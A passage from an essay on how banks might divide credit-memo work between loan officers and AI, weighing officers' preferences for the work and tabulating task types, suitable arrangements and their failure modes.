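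These preferences don't settle what a bank should do, because if it keeps a less accurate officer who likes the work, borrowers bear some of the loss. But the results suggest that a bank that compares only accuracy ignores something many people consider relevant. It can ask its officers which parts of the work they value before it decides what to automate. With the credit memo, officers may care more about judging the borrower than about writing 30 pages, and the three decision points would leave that judgment to them.

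### Matching the choice to the task

| Why the task is hard to split | Choices that suit it | In the credit memo | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts depend on each other | Decision points that affect everything after them, or AI as a critic | The officer sets the question and assumptions, and the AI rewrites the rest | The AI leaves the most important assumption off its list |
| Handing work over takes too long | Open assignment of the whole task to one party | The AI handles small renewals under a named owner, and officers write some memos by hand | The owner can't afford to stop the system |
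| The institution sees only the finished product | Judgements recorded before AI advice, targeted bonuses, process audits and seeded errors | The officer records her recommendation first, and a colleague audits a random sample | Officers produce the right records without doing the thinking |
| A particular person is meant to do the task | The whole task for that person, with AI criticism afterwards | A trainee writes a memo by hand to learn how to judge a loan | Managers keep the task for its own sake after its purpose has gone |
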